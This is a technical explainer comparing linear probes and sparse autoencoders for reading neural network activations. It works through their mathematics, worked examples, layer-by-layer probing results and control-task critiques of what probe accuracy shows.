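# Linear probes and sparse autoencoders: how two ways of reading a neural network's hidden layers compare

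## What linear probes and sparse autoencoders are

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two methods for reading the internal state of a neural network. A network computes long lists of numbers between its input and its output, and researchers use both methods to search those lists for recognisable concepts, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is about weapons". A linear probe is a small classifier. A researcher picks a concept, collects labelled examples of it, and trains the probe to predict the label from the network's numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second neural network, trained without labels. It learns to break the numbers into parts from a large set, with only a few present at a time, and people then try to work out what each part stands for. Probing became popular in the second half of the 2010s, and SAEs for language models date from 2023.

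### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called an activation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one activation per token at every layer. If an activation has 512 entries, it is a point in a 512-dimensional space, which has directions much like those on a map.

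Almost all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe one layer's work as two additions, which come to

new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

where h is the residual-stream vector for one token. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately, and the entries of its wide middle list are what people usually mean by a model's neurons. Because the layers add to the stream and do not replace it, information from an early layer can survive to a much later one. Most probes and SAEs take the residual stream as their input.

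### The linear probe

Suppose the concept is whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". This is one of 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, put together for testing probes. The researcher runs the language model on a set of sentences, saves the activation h from one layer for each sentence, and marks the sentence y = 1 if it has the phrase and y = 0 if it does not. The probe is then

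p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Adding the offset b gives a score that can be any number, and the sigmoid converts that score into a probability p between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction, and w·h grows as h moves along it. "Linear" here means only that the points where p is 0.5 form a flat boundary through activation space, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other.

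Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimize the average of −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p) over the labelled examples, a quantity that gets large when the probe is confidently wrong. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) notes that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights, because with thousands of entries in h and only a few hundred examples, some choice of w will separate the two classes by luck. The network stays frozen, and training changes only w and b.

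A cruder method skips the regression and sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. Both methods produce one direction for one concept. A good score on fresh examples means that a flat boundary in activation space separates the two classes. It does not show that the network uses that direction, and there are limits to what a linear readout can recover.

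### Why researchers wanted a dictionary of directions

A probe finds only what someone chose to label. To learn what else a network represents, researchers first examined individual neurons to see what made each one respond, but the results were often discouraging. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends) and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

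The leading explanation has been superposition, the storing of more concepts than an activation has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give every concept its own direction, with some overlap. The overlap causes interference, because a concept that is present also registers slightly along the directions that overlap with its own. This interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once, and most concepts, such as living rooms, appear in very little text.

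Superposition in this sense takes for granted the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions:

h ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction and each α is the strength of that concept in the present input. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, on which all concepts work this way, from a weaker one on which some do. The success of linear probes on many models and concepts supports the weaker version. Against the strong one they list concepts that lie along curved surfaces and computations that depend on nonlinear interactions, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. They are just as careful about superposition, which they call a hypothesis and not an established fact about large language models.

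If both hypotheses hold, each activation is the sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. Recovering such a dictionary from examples is an old problem called sparse coding. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used sparse coding to break natural images into parts, which they compared with the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

Recent papers question this motive for SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examines the image model that supplied the most famous polysemantic neurons and attributes their polysemanticity to ordinary faults in the model's architecture, not superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what language-model neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of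 the cases they sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. The language-model results apply to neurons inside the MLP blocks. Nothing in a transformer's design singles out individual entries of the residual stream as meaningful units, so one still has to search for directions there. But the results weaken the argument that interpreting a network requires training a second one.

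### The sparse autoencoder

Two groups brought SAEs to language models at almost the same time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a single-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions.

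An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation h into a much longer list z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from z:

z = f(E·h + a)

ĥ = D·z + c

E and D are tables of weights, a and c are offsets, f is a simple non-linear function, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Each entry of z is a latent. Column i of D is the direction for latent i, and the decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results. The columns of D form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a width 32 times the length of the activation, which is 73,728 latents for the open model Gemma-2-2B.

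Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(z)

over a very large number of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S, is a penalty on codes with many active latents, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The usual measure of the outcome is L0, the average number of latents with a non-zero value per token. An SAE with a width of 73,728 and an L0 of 80 describes each token with about 80 directions out of its 73,728.

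SAE designs differ mostly in the function f and the penalty S. The 2023 SAEs used ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The early designs penalised L1, the sum of the latents' sizes, rather than L0, because L0 is a count that changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The L1 penalty depends on how large the latents are as well as how many are active, so it pulls all their values down, which researchers call shrinkage. An SAE could also lower this penalty without becoming any sparser, by making its latents tiny and its decoder directions long, so designers fix every decoder direction at length 1.

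Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK function keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the designer fixes L0 directly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues gave each latent its own threshold in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). Their JumpReLU function outputs zero below the threshold and the unchanged value above it. Suppose a latent gets a value of 0.2 from interference when its concept is absent and 0.9 when it is present. ReLU would keep both values. Subtracting 0.3 first would remove the 0.2 but also reduce the 0.9 to 0.6. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 outputs 0 and 0.9. Training again has no slope to follow when adjusting the thresholds, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated how the average loss over many activations would change if a threshold moved slightly.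 This let them train on L0 itself. On Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK SAEs of the same sparsity.

Good reconstruction alone does not make an SAE informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. Real SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. The largest SAE in that study had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from GPT-4. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Some latents are also dead, meaning they no longer respond to any input. In that SAE 7% were dead, but without countermeasures the share in the team's tests could reach 90%.

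### A worked example

A two-dimensional example is enough to show how both methods work. Three concepts have directions of length 1, set 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The SAE uses these directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with ReLU and no offsets. The input contains the first concept at strength 0.9, so h = (0.9, 0).

The encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and gets 0.9, −0.45 and −0.45. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the latents (0.9, 0, 0). The decoder computes 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0), which is exactly h, with one latent active. A probe for the first concept, with w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5, gives a score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a probability of sigmoid(0.4), or about 0.60.

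With the L1 penalty, the reconstruction would no longer be perfect. If the first latent has the value v, the loss is (0.9 − v)² + λv, which is smallest at v = 0.9 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's value in the trained SAE would be 0.8 instead of 0.9. This reduction of 0.1 is called shrinkage.

If the second concept is also present at strength 0.9, the activation becomes (0.45, 0.78). The latents are then (0.45, 0.45, 0), which identify the right two concepts but at half their strength, and the rebuilt activation is half as long as it should be. The probe's score falls to −0.05 and its probability to 0.49, although the first concept is as strong as before. Fitting three directions into a plane is an extreme case. The overlaps can be far smaller in a space of thousands of dimensions, but the same kind of interference affects both methods.

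### How latents get their names

Training an SAE produces numbered latents without descriptions. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use automated interpretation, in which a language model writes the descriptions. Cunningham and colleagues collect passages on which a latent is active and ask GPT-4 to describe what the passages have in common. Given only this description, the language model then predicts how active the latent will be on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

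They print the results for the first five latents of one dictionary. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so these examples were not hand-picked. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. A latent for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description. In the early layers, SAE latents still scored well above single entries of the residual stream and random directions on average, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer.

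A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate either. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description covering every use of "stop" still scored well. A latent's name is therefore best treated as a guess, and often one that is too broad.

### From labels to concepts, and back again

Before applying the function f, the encoder computes a weighted sum of h plus an offset for each latent, which is the same formula as a probe's score. An SAE is therefore like a bank of many thousands of probe-like readouts, but its weights are learned differently. A probe learns its weights from labeled examples of one concept that the researcher chose, whereas an SAE learns them without labels, by being trained to reconstruct activations from only a few latents at a time. An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody had in mind, but its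 training doesn't ensure that any particular concept will get its own latent. It is also far larger than a probe. For Gemma-2-2B, a probe on the residual stream has about 2,300 weights, and the SAE with 73,728 latents has about 340 million.

An SAE probe combines the two by training a linear classifier on the latents instead of on h. Kantamneni and colleagues run every labelled example through an existing SAE, average each latent over the positive examples and over the negative ones, and rank the latents by the size of the difference. For example, a latent that averages 0.8 on sentences with "living room" and 0.1 on the others ranks above one that averages 0.4 and 0.3. They then fit a logistic regression on the top k latents, using k = 16 for classifiers that a person can inspect and k = 128 for better performance.

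A k-sparse probe may use only k chosen inputs, which can be latents or neurons. Gao and colleagues use k = 1. For each of 61 labelled datasets, they fit a separate probe on every latent and keep the best one, to test whether the SAE has found the concept by itself. Researchers use SAE probes in the hope that latents are already close to concepts, so that a classifier built on a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns from the training set.

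### Scoring a classifier

The common measure for all these classifiers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be calculated without choosing a cut-off for "yes". For the same reason, a high AUROC does not guarantee that a cut-off chosen on one set of texts will suit another.

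That matters because classifiers are often used on texts unlike those they were trained on, which is called distribution shift. Kantamneni and colleagues create this shift deliberately by training on prompts in one language and testing on another, or by training on historical figures and testing on cartoon characters. A classifier that relies on an incidental feature of its training texts may do very well on held-out examples of the same kind but fail on the shifted ones.

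A text produces activations at every token, but a classifier takes a single input, so researchers must choose how to reduce them to one, and this choice can change the results considerably. The simplest option is to use only the last token's activations, since attention lets that token draw on everything before it. Pooling instead combines the values from all the tokens, for example by taking their average or maximum. If a latent has the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0 over four tokens, the last token gives 0, the average gives 0.225 and the maximum gives 0.9. When a concept appears at only one word in a long document, the average may dilute the signal and the last token may miss it. The maximum preserves the signal, but a single false activation anywhere in the text can also produce a high value.

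## The first layer-by-layer measurements with linear probes

A probe's score depends heavily on which layer supplies the activations. In 2016 Alain and Bengio used this to study networks. They trained a separate linear classifier on every layer of an image network and found that the error fell at almost every step from the first layer to the last. In language models, accuracy often levels off or peaks before the last layer. Much of the difference is due to which labels the probes predict.

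### A classifier on every layer

The networks in the 2016 study sort pictures into categories, such as the ten digits or 1,000 kinds of object, so each probe needs one output per category. For the activation h of layer k, the probe is

p = softmax(W·h + b)

W has one row of weights for each category, so W·h + b is a list of scores. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. With two categories, the softmax probe is equivalent to the sigmoid probe. Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct category.

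In normal training, error signals flow backwards from a classifier into the layers below it and change them. If the probes' errors did this, the layers would start to adapt to the probes, so Alain and Bengio block the gradient where each probe attaches. Their diagrams mark each of these connections with a diode, an electronic part that lets current through in only one direction. They compare the probes to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. Because the probes don't change the network, they can take readings while it is still learning. For a finished network, it is quicker to run each image through once and save the activations. With one large network, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second by running the network and 6,000 by reading saved activations from disk.

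Several people suggested using small multi-layer networks as probes. Alain and Bengio thought this premature, because training the probes would no longer be a convex problem. A difference between two layers' probe results could then be due only to a bad training run.

### Why deeper layers do better with less information

The falling error is puzzling at first. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, if Y is computed from X and Z is computed from Y alone, then

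I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Each layer works only with what earlier layers pass on, so a deep layer cannot contain more information about the picture, or about its label, than the pixels do. Yet probes do worst on the pixels.

This is because a linear classifier can only use information that is in a suitable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw computer data for the same lion. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let someone recognise the lion in time to escape.

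A two-pixel network shows how a layer can lose information and still help a probe. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let the label be "yes" when they differ. No straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a linear probe on the pixels gets at most three of the four cases right. Now suppose the first layer computes

u = x₁ + x₂ and v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The score u − 2v is 1 for the two "yes" cases and 0 for the others, so a linear probe on this layer can classify all four inputs correctly. But the layer no longer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0). If all four inputs are equally likely, the pixels carry 2 bits of information and the layer carries 1.5, and both include the 1 bit that makes up the label.

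A probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can predict a label from a layer's activations, so a low score at an early layer doesn't mean that the information is missing. The last layer scores well because the network is trained to produce its own output with a linear classifier on that layer. Training doesn't explicitly require the middle layers to work well with a linear classifier, and Alain and Bengio were surprised by how regularly probe accuracy improved across them.

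### Digits, photographs and an unused half of a network

Their first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a small network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They placed probes before and after nearly every operation. Before training, when the weights were still random, the probes' error already fell from 8% to 2% along the network, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at every step except the first fully connected layer, where it rose slightly.

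The untrained network's random non-linear combinations of pixels make digits easier to separate, so a good probe score at some layer does not prove that a network has learned anything about the label. Researchers later introduced controls for this, including probes trained on random labels.

The next network was ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. It has 16 blocks, each of which adds its output to a running activation, much as transformer layers add to the residual stream. Researchers had been debating whether such blocks refine one representation bit by bit or change it fundamentally at certain points. The obvious candidates were three places where the network reduces the image's resolution and increases the number of channels, which are grids of numbers that each track one visual pattern. A probe on the input had an error of 0.99, about the same as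 guessing. The errors on the blocks were:

| Blocks | Channels | Error at the first of these blocks | Error at the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The third change of resolution brought the largest drop, from 0.51 to 0.41, while the other two made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came between blocks of the same shape, which suggests gradual refinement.

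Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image, so the probes in the table received one number per channel. The probe at the last block received 2,048 numbers, while the one at the input received only three, one each for red, green and blue. Deeper probes therefore had more information, and a linear classifier given all the pixels could do better than the 0.99 error at the input. But the number of channels can't explain the whole trend, because the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks with 1,024 channels each.

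Inception v3, another ImageNet network, has an auxiliary branch, a second classifier attached partway along that helps with training and can be removed afterwards. Alain and Bengio suspected this branch might learn faster than the main one. They probed the network at four points over two weeks of training and found that the branch was only slightly ahead. The probes' error again fell smoothly with depth.

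They also used probes to find a fault. They built a network of 128 fully connected layers for MNIST, normally too deep to train, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network then trained successfully, but probes showed that the first half was passing on no useful signal, although its weights were not zero. The training loss alone would not have revealed this. Because the network was deliberately badly designed, the experiment shows that probes can detect such a fault, but not how often it occurs in practice.

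### Very wide layers

The early layers of Inception v3 produce a few million numbers per image. A probe with 1,000 categories would need billions of weights for one of these layers, far more than the network itself has. Such a probe could also memorise its training examples. Other researchers had just shown that large networks can fit random labels on ImageNet, and Alain and Bengio note that a probe that did the same would measure nothing.

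Pooling solved this for ResNet-50. For Inception v3 they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen entries, the same ones for every image. This treats layers unequally, keeping a quarter of a layer with 4,000 entries but only about 0.2% of one with 426,320. They admit they found no fair solution, though 13 of the 17 probes were on layers with more than 100,000 entries. They also considered learning a projection to fewer dimensions, but the projection could need even more weights than the probe. On MNIST they used early stopping, ending a probe's training when its error on a separate set of images stopped improving.

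A transformer's residual stream has only a few thousand entries per token, so the problem is smaller there. It is larger again with sparse autoencoders, whose codes can have a million entries. Choosing k latents before training an SAE probe is one way to limit it.

### Labels the network was not trained on

All these probes predicted the labels that the network was learning to predict. Alain and Bengio pointed out that a probe could use any other labels, but did not test how accuracy on them would change with depth. A language model's last layer is trained to predict the next token. This training does not directly require the layer to keep other properties of the text, such as whether a statement is true, in a form that a linear classifier can read.

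Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They probed each layer of an image transformer, pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, for the categories of four other datasets. The final layer did well on photographs of flowers and ordinary objects. Middle layers did better on object photographs with altered contrast or added noise, which look less like the pretraining images. The team then fine-tuned the network on each dataset, using the same labels that the probes were trained to predict. Accuracy then rose through to the last layers, as in 2016.

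A second explanation for the mid-depth peak is the way language models learn. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) evaluated every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks, some of which used no probe. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. They then probed five image transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy rose to the last layer in four of them and peaked in the middle only in AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, as language models predict text token by token. They concluded that this autoregressive training is the main cause of the peak.

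Their ImageNet test was easy for the final layers, however, at least for the model trained on labelled photographs. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones. Averaged over 15 image models, most of them not autoregressive, the depth at which the probes did best moved earlier as the corruption became more severe. The training objective may well matter, but so does how much the data the probe has to classify differs from the pretraining data.

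### Where accuracy peaks in language models

Odonnat and colleagues also ran more than 54,000 probe evaluations on nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The 24 classification tasks cover 31 languages and include news topics, sentiment and sarcasm. The researchers averaged the activations over each text's tokens before fitting a logistic regression.

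Moving the probe from the last layer's residual stream to a point 60% of the way through the model changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points, or about half a point on average. Accuracy improved far more when the probe also read from a different point inside the layer. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each MLP block, and probes on this rescaled copy at 60% depth beat the last-layer baseline by 2.0 to 3.5 points in every model. Rescaling may help by keeping tokens with unusually long vectors from dominating the average. The rescaled copy worked best at about 70% depth in Qwen3 and near 50% in the other two families.

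Other studies also find good results well before the last layer. Kantamneni and colleagues got their best average from ordinary probes at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and, by a slim margin, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

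But a peak in the middle isn't universal:

- Accuracy can reach a plateau. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used probes to predict which prompts would derail a model with 70 billion parameters. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.
- It can dip and recover. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance on several kinds of text task improves up to the middle layers, gets worse, and then recovers near the top. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the final one.
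- It can also rise to the end. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), probes that identified the type of task in a prompt kept improving with depth in GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium.

Small differences between layers are also somewhat suspect, because when a researcher tries many layers and reports the best test score, part of that score is luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this effect by choosing the layer on one part of the data and testing it on another. Choosing the layer by its test score had inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The upper end of that range is larger than most of the residual-stream gains at 60% depth, but too small to explain a gap of 16%.

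The choice of layer matters in practice because the standard way to monitor a model with probes is to fit a logistic regression on one particular layer, according to Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). It may also affect comparisons with SAEs. In a comment on Kantamneni and Engels's post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), one reader argued that using the same layer for every task puts SAE probes at a disadvantage. A concept might correspond to a few latents at one layer but not at the chosen one. An ordinary probe can still combine many weakly related directions there, whereas a probe limited to a few latents has fewer to combine. Someone replied that this was possible in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference. Repeating the comparison at several layers would show whether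 it does.

### Both methods on every layer of an Othello model

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, applied probes and SAEs to all eight layers of Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict the next move in Othello. In this game, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's discs. The training data lists the moves from games of random legal play, but not the state of the board, which determines which moves are legal.

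Earlier researchers had recovered the board from the model's activations with non-linear probes. Neel Nanda then showed that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". Whether a disc is black depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has. As in the two-pixel example, no flat boundary gives the combination of these facts, even if each is easy to read separately. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong labels.

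Du and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, the player's own or the opponent's. Accuracy increased with depth in both of their runs. The model needs this information to find legal moves, although it was not trained on these labels.

Du and colleagues searched the SAEs for latents that predicted the state of a particular square with an AUROC above 0.7, then counted which squares came up most often across ten SAEs with different random starts. In layer 1 these were mainly corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4 the central squares, where discs flip often, became more prominent. The corresponding maps for the probes showed no clear pattern. Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs reveal more distinct features, while probes mainly find whatever helps classification. However, they made the probe maps by counting MLP neurons whose weights pointed in a similar direction to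 the probe's. The two sets of maps therefore show different quantities and could differ even if both methods had found the same features.

The team also studied stability, a more strategic property. A disc is stable if the opponent can no longer flip it. They calculated stability for 104,000 board positions and looked for latents that predicted it for a given square with an AUROC above 0.8. Most of these latents were in layers 2 to 4, which suggests that the model computes stability early and uses later layers for other things. The probes' accuracy, by contrast, rose steadily across the layers.

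The evidence for that reading is mixed. In the first run, the best latent was in layer 2 and scored 0.95, but others scored 0.88 in layer 1 and 0.85 in layer 7, so the cut-off at 0.8 makes the layers look more different than they are. In the second run, one latent passed the cut-off on six or seven squares in every layer from 4 to 8. The highest scores in layer 2 were for corner squares, where any disc is stable as soon as a player places it. A latent that detected an occupied corner would score just as well, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stability latents may be combinations of such simpler features.

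The researchers also came up with the concept of stability themselves, labelled the boards for it and then searched for SAE latents that matched. They could have trained a linear probe on the same labels at every layer, which would have shown whether stability really fades after layer 4 or only becomes harder to find in single latents.

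## Control experiments: what a probe's accuracy does and does not show

If a probe's accuracy on fresh examples is well above guessing, the activation contains the information. That accuracy is only partial evidence that a simple classifier can read the information out easily, and it doesn't show whether the network uses it. Saying that the network "knows" something because a probe scores well treats these three separate claims as one.

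Suppose a network's last activation has two entries, h = (a, b), and the network outputs "yes" whenever a is positive. If b is positive exactly when the text is in French, a linear probe will detect French perfectly, even though setting b to zero would leave every output unchanged.

Accuracy only partly answers the second question because the probe is trained on labelled examples and may learn the task from them. Probes did well even on Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, and much later work has tried to separate what the activations supply from what the probe learns.

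### Random labels for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses part-of-speech tagging as its main example. The probe takes the activation for one word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. It could succeed because the activation represents grammar. But it could also identify the word from the activation and apply a tag learned for that word, such as noun for "pizza". This works well because most words nearly always have the same tag.

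Their control task measures how far a probe can get by memorising words:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags coming up more often.
2. Relabel the whole corpus. If "pizza" drew the past-tense verb tag, it has that tag everywhere, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations with the new labels, and test it on held-out sentences.
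4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Grammar doesn't help predict the random tags, so the probe has to identify each word and recall its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never appeared in training.

Hewitt and Liang ran this on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers instead of attention. They used about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated text. The results, in per cent, were:

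| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, which is less surprising given that it has about 46,000 weights (45 tags times 1,024 entries per activation). Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the one-hidden-layer probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not.

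Linear probes are not always good enough, though. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The simplest probe, linear in each of the two words' activations, scored 89.0%, and a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. The probe with the hidden layer also scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about sentence structure may not be available to the simpler probe, and that a researcher might sometimes accept a less selective probe.

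Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The linear tagging probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). On an untrained network running on ELMo's word embeddings, the probe scored 96.3%, only 0.3 points lower than on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word, which is easier there. A difference of less than a point between two layers may therefore have little to do with grammar.

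### What the control score depends on

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task, since the labels are random. If so, the control score should be about the same whatever activations the probe gets. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), using the small version of GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights. A linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% on the trained model to 35.8% on the random one. For a probe with hidden layers, it fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

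They also tested an alternative to probes, which keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and trains a prefix that gets the model itself to output the tag. On the trained model, this prompting method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. On the random model, it scored 13.1% on the real tags, close to the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8%. The random-model test therefore suggests that the prompting method learned the least on its own, the opposite of what its low selectivity suggests.

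Selectivity depends on both the probe and the set of activations. Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the layer results already relies on this, because it assumes that words are easier to recognise from some layers than from others. The control score is a poor basis for ranking different methods, but it can still be used to estimate how well a given probe on a given layer could do by recognising words alone. A high control score shows that the probe could have memorised the real tags, but doesn't prove that it did.

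The control also has to match the shortcut the probe might take. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that random word labels suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences. Someone probing for false statements would need to identify a different shortcut, such as the topic, and design a control for it.

### Information and the effort of reading it

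*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues against the whole preference for weak probes. In it, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. If T is the tag and R the activation,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once the activation is known. The second quantity can't be calculated directly, but a probe puts a ceiling on it. If q(t | r) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag, then

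I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − average of −log₂ q(t | r)

A better probe makes the average smaller and brings the bound closer to the true value, so the best probe for this purpose is the most accurate one available, however complex it is.

For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT, an early transformer language model, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. Pimentel and colleagues also trained probes on fastText vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. The best of these left 0.39 bits, which lowers the bound to 3.22 bits. The estimated gain from BERT's use of context was therefore about 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). In Basque the estimated gain was −0.06 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations still identify the word, so even these strong probes missed some of the information.

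Pimentel and colleagues' argument also implies that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, as long as different sentences produce different activations. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so by the data processing inequality no information about grammar is lost. The results of a perfect probe would therefore depend only on English, and researchers would learn nothing about BERT from them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but they don't offer a way to measure that ease.

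They also object to control tasks because they consider memorising words part of knowing a language and see no reason to penalise it. The practical difference may be small. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found Hewitt and Liang's criterion almost equivalent to the comparison with a simpler representation, in theory and in experiments.

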